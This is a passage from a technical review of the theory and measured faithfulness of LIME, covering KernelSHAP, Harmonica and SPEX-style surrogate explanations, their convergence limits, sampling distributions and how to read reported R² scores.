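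Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME-Binomial. The theorems alone do not establish this, because they give only upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs. But the conclusion is right for small bandwidths. The previous section used the average squared importance weight to measure how many more samples reweighting requires. For uniform masks reweighted to a keep probability p, this average is (2p² + 2(1 − p)²)^d. With 20 patches, one direct draw is worth about 87 uniform masks at p = 3/4 and about a million at σ = 0.25, where p is almost 1.

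This argument does not apply to the software's defaults, because Tan and colleagues combined Euclidean distances with a bandwidth meant for cosine distance. (The software also halves the exponent, so the weight of 10⁻⁷⁰ would be about 10⁻³⁵, still negligible.) With cosine distance, a mask that removes half the patches has weight 0.50. One direct draw is worth only 1.12 uniform masks for an image of 20 patches, and with 1,000 masks the ridge penalty shrinks the slopes by about 1%, so tiny weights do not explain any instability in LIME at its default settings.

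### A formula for the limit

The limit has an explicit formula because LIME treats all features alike. Under the effective distribution for text or images, every mask entry has the same variance v, and every pair of entries has the same correlation ρ. Let C_i be the covariance between the entry of feature i and the model's output. The formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derive can then be rearranged as

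slope of feature i = (C_i − κ · ΣC_k) / (v(1 − ρ)), with κ = ρ / (1 + (d − 1)ρ),

where the sum runs over all features. For tables, where the entries are independent, κ is zero and the slope is a covariance divided by a variance, as before.

The correction matters for text because a mask that keeps one word tends to keep many others. The output may therefore be higher when a word is kept only because more of the other words are kept too. The formula compensates by subtracting a share of the other words' covariances. For a text of 50 words, it subtracts 92% of the average covariance, so a word's weight mostly measures how that word compares with the average word.

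The limit is linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The explanation of a random forest is therefore the average of the explanations of its trees. For a fixed set of masks, linearity holds exactly, even with the ridge penalty, but feature selection breaks it. Linearity also limits how much a small change to the model can change the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg's bound for tables implies that, with ten columns, if two models never differ by more than 0.01, their lists of weights differ by at most about 0.14 in Euclidean distance.

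At infinite bandwidth, the limit for images is twice the patch's Fourier coefficient. The text version has a different limit because its masks are not uniform even before weighting. Three given words all remain in about a quarter of the masks, compared with an eighth under uniform sampling.

### Models that need several features at once

A formula for the limit lets us calculate LIME's output for a model whose behaviour is already known. Garreau and Mardaoui study a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a given set is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. If LIME paints removed patches black and the shape lies across p patches, the detector is an AND of those p patches.

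If the whole shape lies in one patch, that patch receives weight 1 and every other patch receives 0, at any bandwidth. If the shape extends over p patches, each of those patches receives about 1/2^(p−1) when the bandwidth is large. Experiments on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks and default settings, agreed with the formula. If even one pixel of the shape falls in a neighbouring patch, the original patch's weight halves, so the weights depend partly on where the segmentation algorithm draws its boundaries.

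Mardaoui and Garreau prove the corresponding result for a model that checks whether p given words are all present. Those words get clearly positive weights, while all other weights shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. The table evaluates both formulas at the default bandwidth, for an image of 100 patches and a very long text. The weights are in the software's 0/1 units, so each is the predicted fall in output when one feature is removed. Removing any one of the p features from the intact input actually lowers the output by 1.

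| Features that must all be present | Weight of each, image | Weight of each, long text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

For long conjunctions, non-uniform sampling makes LIME better at finding the features the model depends on. The image version samples almost uniformly and fails to detect long conjunctions. Only about one of its 1,000 random masks keeps all ten patches of a ten-patch shape, so sampling noise is as large as the weights. The text version draws more masks that remove only a few words, and its weights for a ten-word conjunction are about 40 times as large.

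Because of linearity, the same formulas cover decision trees that test for words. Mardaoui and Garreau use a tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In 0/1 notation, the tree is the sum of products z₁ + (1 − z₁)z₂z₃. For a long text, the values in the table give "food" a weight of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 and the other two words 0.63 − 0.43 = 0.20 each. On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, 100 runs of LIME agreed with the theory, and words near the root of the tree got larger weights.

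### Linear models

For a model that is linear in the pixels, LIME gives each patch a weight equal to the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the original pixel and its replacement. To see whether this helps with real networks, which are not linear, Garreau and Mardaoui replaced each network with a linear approximation, using its average gradient along the straight path from the replacement image to the original. Applying the formula to this approximation gives the sum of the patch's pixel scores under integrated gradients, another explanation method.

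They then compared the five patches that each method ranked highest for each of 1,000 images, measuring overlap as the number of shared patches divided by the number of distinct patches across the two lists. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer trained on small images, 0.71 for one with twelve layers, and 0.35 for the much larger InceptionV3. A random choice would score about 0.05. The formula for linear models therefore predicts LIME's output less accurately as networks grow, and the exact weights differed considerably even where the lists agreed.

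Text classifiers are often linear in TF-IDF scores, which are higher for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. For these classifiers, Mardaoui and Garreau find that LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's score, if the bandwidth is infinite and no word dominates the text. The factor exceeds 1 because the software rescales each document's scores to unit length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the others. LIME still ranks the words correctly.

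### Missing features and changing signs in tables

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) published the first theoretical analysis of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied linear models under a simplified version of tabular LIME, which weights samples by the distance between the actual values instead of by the number of changed bins. As the number of samples grows, the explanation's weights approach values proportional to the model's coefficients, with zero for columns that the model ignores.

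The constant of proportionality varies between columns and depends on the bandwidth, and it can be zero at one bandwidth. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other columns that don't affect the output, a bandwidth of 1 gives weights of 11.4 and −4.1, although x₁ and x₂ matter equally. At a bandwidth of 0.53, x₂ disappears from the explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg later analysed a version of LIME much closer to the real software. They found that, for a linear model, the number of bins can cause this but the bandwidth cannot. A column's weight is its coefficient times the difference between the mean of the original's bin and the average of the other bins' means. Suppose a column is spread evenly between −10 and 10, its coefficient is 1, and the original value is slightly above 0. With four bins, the original lies in a bin with mean 2.5. The other means are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, so the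 weight is 3.3. With five bins, the original lies in the middle bin, which has mean 0. The other four means also average to 0, so LIME gives the column a weight of 0.

For non-linear models, changing the bandwidth can even change the sign of a weight. This happened to one column of a wine dataset. Mardaoui and Garreau also observed it in a text, where the weight of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Such a reversal requires an interaction, like the one that gave tabular LIME the wrong sign for z₁z₂.

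Garreau and von Luxburg also write that all of LIME's coefficients go to zero as the bandwidth shrinks. Their plots show this, but it does not follow from their formula. For a linear model, the formula does not contain the bandwidth. For other models, the coefficient it gives for a column tends to the average change in output when that column alone leaves its bin, which is what a local explanation should measure. The zeros in the plots presumably come from the ridge penalty, which dominates when the sample weights become tiny, as in the analysis by Tan and colleagues.

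### How close is the limit to the model?

The convergence theorems provide the kind of guarantee that Zhang and colleagues ask for, under LIME's own distribution. The limiting surrogate has the least possible squared error under the effective distribution. If the computed coefficients, including the constant, are within ε of the limit, the computed and limiting surrogates differ by at most ε√(d + 1) on any mask, so the truthful gap under the effective distribution is at most (d + 1)ε². LIME therefore does have a theoretical guarantee, although the sample sizes in the theorems are far too large to be practical.

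None of these theorems bounds the fidelity error, the error on any single mask, or the error in the predicted effect of removing a feature. The tree with "food", "about" and "everything" shows how large the error in a predicted effect can be. In a long review that contains all three words, LIME's limiting weights predict that deleting "food" will lower the output by 0.57, but the output does not change because "about" and "everything" are still there. Deleting all three words lowers the output by 1, close to the 0.97 that the weights predict. The theorems describe these weights correctly, but taking more samples would make the wrong prediction for "food" more stable without correcting it.

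On tabular data, the surrogate can be wrong even at the input it is meant to explain. Apart from sampling noise, LIME gives the same explanation to every input in the same bins, so its surrogate cannot match a model that varies within those bins. For a linear model, the surrogate's value at that input is the model's average over the whole box formed by the input's bins. The earlier paper by Garreau and von Luxburg proves a similar result for the simplified version, where the error at the input generally stays away from zero however many samples LIME draws.

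### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, differs from LIME mainly in its weights. Its limit is the list of Shapley values from cooperative game theory, which shows that a surrogate method can have a meaningful limit without uniform masks or even independent features. Shapley values are defined by removing all the features and then restoring them one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is restored, taken over all possible orders.

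As Tan and colleagues set it out, KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate without a penalty and gives a mask that keeps k of d features the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)),

where C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite for the intact input and for the mask that removes everything, which forces the surrogate to equal the model on both. With ten features, a mask that removes one has weight 0.1, and a mask that removes five has weight 0.0014.

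KernelSHAP's distribution is far from uniform, and the features are not independent under it. With ten features, removing a second feature multiplies the weight by 0.13, and removing a third multiplies it by 0.29. Under a product distribution, the two factors would be equal. Any two mask entries also have a correlation of 0.29. The distribution therefore has no readable orthonormal basis, but the limit is still exact for every model.

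The reason is the factor k(d − k). In the least-squares solution, the slope of feature i is a weighted sum of the outputs on the masks. The output on a mask that keeps i and k − 1 other features is multiplied by the mask's weight and by (d − k)/(d − 1). The d − k and d − 1 cancel, which leaves 1/(k · C(d, k)). This is the probability that, in a random order, exactly those k − 1 features come first and i comes next. Masks without i contribute in the same way, but with a minus sign. The slope is therefore the change in output when feature i joins the features before it, averaged over all orders.

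The result has a simple form in terms of parities. The parity of a set S goes from (−1)^|S| with everything removed to 1 with everything kept. That is a rise of 2 if S has an odd number of features and no change if the number is even. The features in S share the rise equally, so

Shapley value of feature i = Σ 2f̂(S)/|S|, summed over the sets S of odd size that contain i.

The linear surrogate leaves out the joint effects of larger sets of features, so its slopes have omitted-variable bias. With KernelSHAP's weights, this bias follows a known rule, and a feature that the model ignores gets a slope of exactly zero. LIME for text cannot guarantee a zero slope for such a feature.

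Shapley values also have a sample bound because they are averages over feature orders. For outputs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that (2/ε²) · log(2d/δ) random orders are enough to estimate every Shapley value within ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ. For 50 features, an accuracy of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 6,100 orders, or 300,000 queries. The bound applies to averaging over orders directly, not to KernelSHAP's regression, which converges to the same values.

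Even when the limit is exact, the surrogate can be far from the model. KernelSHAP guarantees that the two agree on only two masks, and the surrogate has just d + 1 coefficients to approximate the model on the other 2^d − 2. For "not without charm", where the output is z₁z₂, both Shapley values are zero because the only interaction has even size. The surrogate therefore predicts +1 whatever the reader deletes, although deleting either word alone changes the output to −1. If a model outputs 1 only when all ten words are present, and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 0.1. With one word missing, the surrogate predicts 0.9, but the model outputs 0.

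## What do measurements show about LIME's faithfulness?

The theorems describe the weights that LIME converges to but do not bound the distance between the surrogate and the model, so researchers have to measure that distance for each model. Zhang and colleagues published measurements with their objection in 2023, and several groups have published others since.

### The 2023 experiments behind the objection

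Zhang and colleagues explained the predictions of a small convolutional text network, which classified 85.6% of test examples correctly, and of ResNet-101, a standard image network. The text came from SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb, a set of whole reviews in which they treated each sentence as a feature. The images were 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each cut into 16 patches. LIME, SHAP (as KernelSHAP) and Harmonica each used 2,000 masks. Both networks were modest even in 2023, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

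They scored each surrogate by its root-mean-square difference from the model over all masks that remove at most r features, weighting each mask equally. The table gives the results for the smallest neighbourhood, where masks remove at most one feature, and for all masks. Faith-Shap extends Shapley values to pairs of features.

| Method | Terms | SST-2, at most 1 removed | SST-2, all masks | IMDb, at most 1 removed | IMDb, all masks | ImageNet, at most 1 removed | ImageNet, all masks |
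|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | single features | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.242 | 0.326 |
| SHAP | single features | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.085 | 0.167 | 0.120 | 0.312 |
| Faith-Shap | up to pairs | 0.060 | 0.162 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.210 |
| Harmonica | up to pairs | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.052 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| Harmonica | up to triples | 0.043 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.157 |

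Harmonica beat LIME in every column. LIME did worst on the photographs, where its prediction was off by 0.1 or more on 73% of the masks that remove at most one patch. The paper's abstract gives errors "up to 31.8 times lower" than those of other methods, but that ratio compares Harmonica-anchor with Integrated Hessians, a gradient-based method, and the corresponding ratio for LIME is 5.6.

The comparison with Harmonica does not isolate the effect of sampling, because LIME's surrogate had far fewer terms. For 16 patches, a linear surrogate has 17 coefficients. Adding pairs brings the total to 137, and adding triples brings it to 697. Extra terms would lower the error under any sampling distribution. Fitting the same terms to uniform masks and to LIME's masks would isolate the effect of sampling.

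SHAP is a better comparison for LIME because its surrogate is also linear. SHAP had the lower error over all masks of the photographs, 0.312 against LIME's 0.326, so LIME cannot have found the best linear surrogate for uniform masks on every image. With 17 coefficients and 2,000 masks, sampling noise should add about 1% to the squared error, which is too little to explain why LIME's squared error was about 10% higher than SHAP's. LIME was therefore measurably untruthful in Zhang and colleagues' sense in this experiment, even with only linear terms allowed.

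It is less clear that non-uniform sampling caused the extra error. The standard LIME package draws image masks uniformly and its default weights change little, but the experiment used the implementation in Captum, a different library. A narrow kernel could cause the error, but so could a strong penalty on the linear model's weights, which has nothing to do with sampling. On both text datasets, LIME did much better than SHAP over all masks.

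Uniform sampling loses some of its advantage near the input. With at most one patch removed, SHAP was slightly more accurate than Harmonica with pairs on ResNet-101. The gap was wider on ResNet-18, a smaller network, where the error was 0.1034 for SHAP, 0.1468 for Harmonica with pairs and 0.1247 for Harmonica with triples. SHAP was more accurate even though its surrogate is linear and its weights are far from uniform. It benefits from matching the model exactly on the intact image, which is one of the 17 masks in that neighbourhood.

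The size of these errors also depends on what replaces a removed patch. LIME's error over all masks was 0.252 when Zhang and colleagues used the average pixel value and 0.039 when they used a blurred copy of the image. Blurring a patch presumably changes the model's output much less than filling it with the average value, which makes every method's error smaller. An absolute error is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much the output varied.

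### The reported truthful gaps

The paper also reports the truthful gap, which is how much a surrogate's squared error exceeds the lowest achievable with the allowed terms. In the main table, the allowed terms are all those up to triples.

| Method | IMDb | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.343 | 0.738 |
| SHAP | 1.390 | 2.023 |
| Faith-Shap | 15.528 | 0.430 |
| Harmonica, up to pairs | 0.540 | 0.660 |
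| Harmonica, up to triples | 0.174 | 0.246 |

This comparison disadvantages LIME more than the previous one. A linear surrogate has no terms for pairs or triples of features, so the gap includes the square of every such coefficient in the model, however well LIME estimated the single features. The gap is also defined under uniform masks, which Harmonica was fitted to. Even so, LIME came close to Harmonica with pairs on ImageNet, and Faith-Shap beat it without uniform weights.

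A more basic problem is that these numbers cannot be truthful gaps. The text network outputs a probability, so a surrogate that always returned 0 would have a gap of at most 1. LIME's reported gap on IMDb is more than 5, although its squared error on the same dataset was only about 0.008.

A formula in the paper's appendix may explain this. The gap is defined as the sum of the squared coefficient errors, but the formula estimates it by squaring the sum of the errors. Every parity equals +1 on the intact input, so the sum of the errors equals the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the best cubic surrogate's prediction on that input. If the code follows the formula, the table reports the square of this difference, plus sampling noise. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum, so a low value doesn't prove that the coefficients are accurate. The root-mean-square errors in the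 earlier table do not depend on this formula.

The fairest version of the test allows only single features and a constant, which are the terms that LIME reports. The result depends on the dataset. The paper plots these gaps without tabulating them, but its text describes Harmonica as "almost as good as LIME" on SST-2 and reports that Harmonica beat every other method on ImageNet. Both comparisons use the same doubtful formula. The paper's hand-worked polynomials give LIME a linear gap of exactly zero, but that holds only if LIME's effective distribution is uniform.

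### Instability and scores near zero

Tan and colleagues tested whether LIME gives the same explanation each time it is run. They explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from different runs. Overlap was again the number of shared patches divided by the number of distinct patches in the two lists. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the average overlap for ResNet-18 was about 0.4 with more than 2,000 masks, so two lists shared about 11 of their 20 patches. In one example, the overlap was still below 0.4 with 16,384 masks.

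LIME's R² was also close to zero at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5, with 2,048 masks per image, and its surrogate was nearly constant. Tan and colleagues found the same with a small Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network, and with the language model DistilBERT on IMDb reviews at 0.25.

These results come from Euclidean distances with a bandwidth meant for cosine distances, so they do not show how the software behaves with its default settings. But they support the explanation that tiny weights let the ridge penalty dominate. At small bandwidths, LIME became more stable when Tan and colleagues switched the weights off. At bandwidths of 1 and 5, neither the weights nor the penalty made much difference.

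GLIME-Binomial, which draws masks directly from the effective distribution, looks far better at the same bandwidth, with an overlap of 0.998 from 1,024 masks. But according to the formula in the paper, it removes each patch with a probability of about one in nine million at that setting. If the experiment followed the formula, nearly every run would have queried only the intact image, and explanations that never test a patch agree for an uninteresting reason. The results at larger bandwidths are more informative:

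| Bandwidth | Probability of keeping a patch | Overlap with 128 masks | Overlap with 1,024 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

Uniform sampling alone does not make a ranking stable. The sampling in the last row is very close to uniform, yet two runs with 1,024 masks still disagreed on about 4 of the top 20 patches.

Tan and colleagues also measured how far LIME's samples are from the original photograph. The typical distance was about 0.7 times the length of the image's vector of pixel values. Setting half of the pixels to zero would give a ratio of roughly √½, or 0.71, so this result again reflects that a typical sample has about half of the image covered.

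In a study with ten participants per part, people rated GLIME's explanations higher than LIME's. The ratings out of 5 were 3.37 for GLIME and 2.96 for LIME when the model was right, and 3.42 and 2.33 when it was wrong. The first part asked how well an explanation matched the participant's intuition. If a model relies on something odd, a faithful explanation of it should score badly on that question, so the ratings are weak evidence about faithfulness.

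### Fitting on one distribution, evaluating on another

Many disagreements about LIME's accuracy come from scoring it on different inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, distinguishes the fitting distribution, which supplies the samples used to fit the surrogate, from the evaluation distribution, which represents the inputs the user cares about. LIME fits its surrogate to the effective distribution, but the user may care about quite different inputs, such as texts with one or two words deleted.

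Even a suitable evaluation distribution can hide a local failure. If regions A₁, A₂, … divide up the neighbourhood and μ is the evaluation distribution, then

overall squared error = Σ μ(A_k) · (average squared error within A_k).

A region with little probability contributes little to the total, however large the error there.

Burger's first experiment measured the size of this effect using logistic regressions as surrogates, without LIME. The model was a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. For each of 50 points on the network's decision boundary, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 Gaussian perturbations and scored it on 4,500 new ones.

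| Distance from the point explained | Share of samples | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| all distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The error near the target was twice the overall error. At the targets, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The model's output there was between 0.49 and 0.51, so always guessing 0.5 would have been off by at most 0.01. Burger chose points on a curved boundary, where a logistic surrogate fits worst, so the twofold difference in error is not typical of all inputs.

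The second experiment tests ways of generating perturbations and fits no surrogates. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical columns of the Adult census dataset, and about 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or capital loss. When both values are zero, as they are for many people, symmetric noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help (73.20% of records were impossible, against 72.86% with independent noise). Resampling real records produced no impossible records.

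When Burger ran LIME's own generator on a different selection of six columns from the same dataset, only 0.2% of the samples broke a physical constraint, so it would be a mistake to quote the 73% as a finding about LIME. The low rate is also little evidence about LIME on other data, because those six columns did not include capital gains or losses.

Only the third experiment uses LIME's fitting procedure. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 records, using 1,500 samples for each and changing only the source of the samples. Burger then evaluated each surrogate on the 50 real records nearest to the explained one, chosen from those that neither the forest nor the surrogate had used.

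| Source of the samples | Squared error on nearby records | Error at the record explained | Distance of weights from the first row | Top feature differs from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real records from the neighbourhood | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – | – |
| the same, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 8% |
| the same, with every column shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 20% |
| LIME's own generator | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 0.247 | 90% |

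Shuffling the columns breaks the dependence between features, and a readable orthonormal basis requires that independence. Shuffling moved the weights about three times as far as a fresh draw did and changed the top feature in a fifth of the cases, but the error on nearby real records hardly changed.

LIME's own generator had 2.7 times the squared error. It draws values from the whole range of the training set rather than from the neighbourhood, and an anomaly detector flagged 36% of its samples, compared with 10% of unseen real records. Burger cautions that LIME's generator differs from the others in several respects, so the experiment does not identify the cause of the larger error. Still, LIME as configured here described nearby real people less well than the same regression fitted to their neighbours.

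### Sampling or the surrogate?

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) come closer to separating the effects of LIME's sampling from those of its linear surrogate. They compared LIME with two alternatives on five tabular datasets and three types of classifier. LEMON keeps a linear surrogate but draws its samples from a ball around the input, with fewer samples further out. HF-LIME, their own method, samples in the same way but fits a piecewise linear surrogate that can bend and include interactions. They scored all three methods on 50,000 fresh samples from the ball. The table averages the root-mean-square errors over the fifteen combinations of dataset and classifier.

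| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON (new sampling) | HF-LIME (new sampling and surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 | 0.233 | 0.172 | 0.125 |
| LIME's default | 0.422 | 0.174 | 0.147 |

At LIME's default width, changing the sampling removed more than half of the error, and changing the surrogate as well removed only a little more. In four of the fifteen combinations, LIME's error was above 0.5, which is worse than always predicting a probability of one half. So sampling can matter a lot, as Zhang and colleagues suspected. But LEMON's samples are not uniform either. Its advantage comes from fitting the surrogate on the same distribution that Shrestha and colleagues use for scoring, while LIME draws its samples from a different distribution and reweights them.

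In other experiments, the linear surrogate clearly limited how well LIME fit the model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. With LIME's usual linear surrogate, R² ranged from 0.24 on images of handwritten digits to 0.89 on diabetes data. On California house prices it was 0.30, while a surrogate built from a softened decision tree reached 0.96. But more flexible surrogates did not always fit better. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate scored 0.87 and the softened tree 0.71.

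The same experiments show that LIME's explanations can be stable but have low fidelity. Across repeated runs, the linear explanations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 on every dataset. For the Californian house prices it was 0.999, so LIME gave practically the same weights every time, even though the surrogate missed 70% of the variation in the model's output.

An R² of about 0.5 may be fairly typical for tabular data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a median of 0.545 for LIME, with a fifth of the explanations below 0.5. Turning on LIME's binning raised the median to 0.620, but the surrogate then uses bins instead of exact values. Scores from different papers are not strictly comparable because each paper uses its own fitting distribution and some omit the proximity weights.

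### Reading a reported R²

The score that LIME's software returns is

R² = 1 − Σ w(f − g)² / Σ w(f − f̄)²,

where the sums run over the sampled masks, w is a sample's weight, and f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. It compares the surrogate with a constant.

Scoring the surrogate on the samples used to fit it biases R² upward. Even if the outputs had no linear relation to the mask, k features and n equally weighted samples would give an R² of about k/n. At the default settings, this is 0.01 for a text of 50 words and 0.1 for an image of 100 patches. The bias becomes negligible with enough samples per coefficient. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), which compares LIME with sparse explanations anchored at the input, errors on fresh samples never differed by more than 0.005 from errors on the samples used for fitting.

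Fresh samples from the same distribution do not help if that distribution is far from the input. Suppose an image has 100 patches, and the model's output rises in proportion to the number of visible patches until it levels off at 1 with 75 patches. LIME's random masks almost never keep more than 75 patches, so the model is linear on nearly all of them. The default settings would give an R² of about 0.96, with most of the shortfall due to the one intact image that the software adds. Each patch would get a weight of about 0.012, so a reader would expect removing 25 patches from the intact image to lower the output by 0.3, but the output would not change. This kind of saturation is plausible in a classifier that is very confident about the original image.

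A high local R² shows that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well only if the samples are local. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a paper on energy systems, draws this conclusion from a high R², but the score alone does not support it. The documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME, gives two further reasons for caution: the generated samples may be too easy to fit, or the weights may leave a neighbourhood too small to be interesting.

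Different sets of weights can also have the same score. In Burger's third experiment, weights and top features changed while the error stayed the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found a similar result when it replaced exact values with coarse bins. With three bins of equal width, LIME's weight for age changed by more than its run-to-run noise, while the median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition.

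A low score is easier to interpret, but it does not mean that the weights are wrong as averages. For example, the best linear surrogate for z₁z₂ under uniform masks is truthful but scores zero, which means that its weights are useless for predicting the effect of removing a particular word. R² also cannot establish whether LIME is truthful, because it combines errors in the reported coefficients with the effect of terms that the surrogate leaves out.

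Users can directly test the effect of removing each patch alone. For an image of 100 patches, this takes 100 more queries, a tenth of LIME's default number, and would immediately reveal the saturated model.

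## Which surrogate explanations do carry guarantees?

Testing removals one at a time checks a single explanation after LIME has produced it, whereas other surrogate methods have proofs about what they will return. One of these is Harmonica, but its user must list the allowed terms in advance, and listing every triple of words in a 1,000-word text would mean about 166 million terms. Its proof also holds only when masks are sampled uniformly. More recent methods relax one or the other of these conditions, though their proofs often cover only part of what they do in practice.

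### Finding large coefficients without listing them

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, keep the ordinary Fourier expansion, with uniform masks as the standard. Their method assumes that only a few coefficients are large, as Harmonica's does, but it designs its masks so that it can find those coefficients without trying every set of features. It has three steps:

1. **Sort the coefficients into bins.** SPEX draws b random groups of features. For each of the 2^b combinations of groups, it starts from one fixed mask and flips the entries of every group in the combination. On these masks, the parities of two sets are identical if, for every group, both sets share an odd number of features with it or both share an even number. All the coefficients therefore fall into 2^b bins, and a fast Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs gives the exact sum of the coefficients in each bin.
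2. **Identify the large coefficients.** SPEX repeats the batch with an extra set of entries flipped. The coefficient of a set S changes sign if S shares an odd number of features with the flipped set. Each repetition thus answers one yes/no question about S, and about t·log₂(d) answers identify any set of up to t features. The flipped sets come from BCH codes, which engineers use to correct transmission errors, so a few wrong answers do no harm.
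3. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX uses three independent groupings. Once it has found a coefficient, it subtracts it from the matching bins in all three, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin.

With 100 words and b = 8, the 166,751 parities of up to three words share 256 bins, or about 650 per bin. The method works only if nearly all the parities have coefficients close to zero.

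The formulas for the sum in each bin and for the sign changes are exact. Kang and colleagues also prove that the decoder identifies S correctly if the number of wrong answers plus the number of features in S is at most t, which they set to 5. They do not prove how often a large coefficient is alone in its bin or how close the final surrogate is to the model, and they leave both to future work. The accuracy of SPEX on a language model is therefore known only from measurement.

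The number of queries SPEX needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but it is high even for few features. With b = 8, SPEX needs 21,504 queries for 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for 1,000 to 2,000. The table gives the R² of several surrogates on 10,000 fresh uniform masks per input. The models were DistilBERT for film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA.

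| Task | Features | SPEX | LIME | Linear fit to uniform masks | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The comparison between LIME and the linear fit to uniform masks bears on the objection by Zhang and colleagues. Both surrogates are linear, but only LIME weights its samples by proximity. Their scores differ by at most 0.02 in 16 of the 17 groups of inputs that Kang and colleagues tested, even though the test masks are uniform. LIME's weights therefore lowered its score very little here, and its main limitation was the lack of interactions. A narrower kernel could have lowered the score more. Weights can matter much more in other methods, such as KernelSHAP,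 whose squared error on the longest reviews was about 18 times that of a constant.

For HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, SPEX scored 0.67, below the 0.72 of a regression on all singles, pairs and triples. Its perfect score on reviews of 8 to 15 words is also less impressive than it looks, because for up to 14 words its nominal number of queries exceeds the number of possible masks.

Uniform masks offer some protection even without a proof for the whole method, because by Parseval's identity, measuring the error on fresh masks also checks all the coefficients. If the squared error is at most 1 on every mask, 10,000 fresh masks give 95% confidence that the true mean squared error exceeds the measured one by at most 0.012.

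### Letting decision trees do the search

Tens of thousands of queries to a large language model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer because it uses a regularity in the coefficients. When a set of features has a large coefficient, the subsets formed by removing one feature usually have large coefficients too. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of these subsets also had coefficients among the largest. Butler and colleagues call such interactions hierarchical. They observed this pattern for some models and inputs, but no theorem guarantees it.

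ProxySPEX queries the model on random uniform masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are sums of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The method then converts the trees into a Fourier expansion. A node that splits on feature i computes

(1 + z_i)/2 · g_keep(z) + (1 − z_i)/2 · g_remove(z),

where g_keep and g_remove are the functions that its two branches compute. Working up from the leaves gives every coefficient of the trees exactly. ProxySPEX keeps the largest of these, and about 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full expansion. It can also refit them to the model's outputs.

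The conversion is exact for the trees, but nothing guarantees that the trees match the model, although they often matched it well in the experiments. On sentiment and captioning, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries and was three to five times as fast overall. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times d·log₂(d) masks for d features, which is about 4,900 to 19,700 for a text of 300 words. They chose this rule by analogy with compressed sensing and say that compressed sensing's bounds do not directly apply.

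Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirm that the method can fail when interactions are not hierarchical. The model 1/2 + z₁z₂z₃z₄/2 is an extreme case. Trees grow one split at a time, and splitting on any one of the four words does not reduce the error, so the first split is arbitrary. SPEX avoids this problem because it searches for the set of four directly and can still tolerate one wrong answer.

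### Searching under any product distribution

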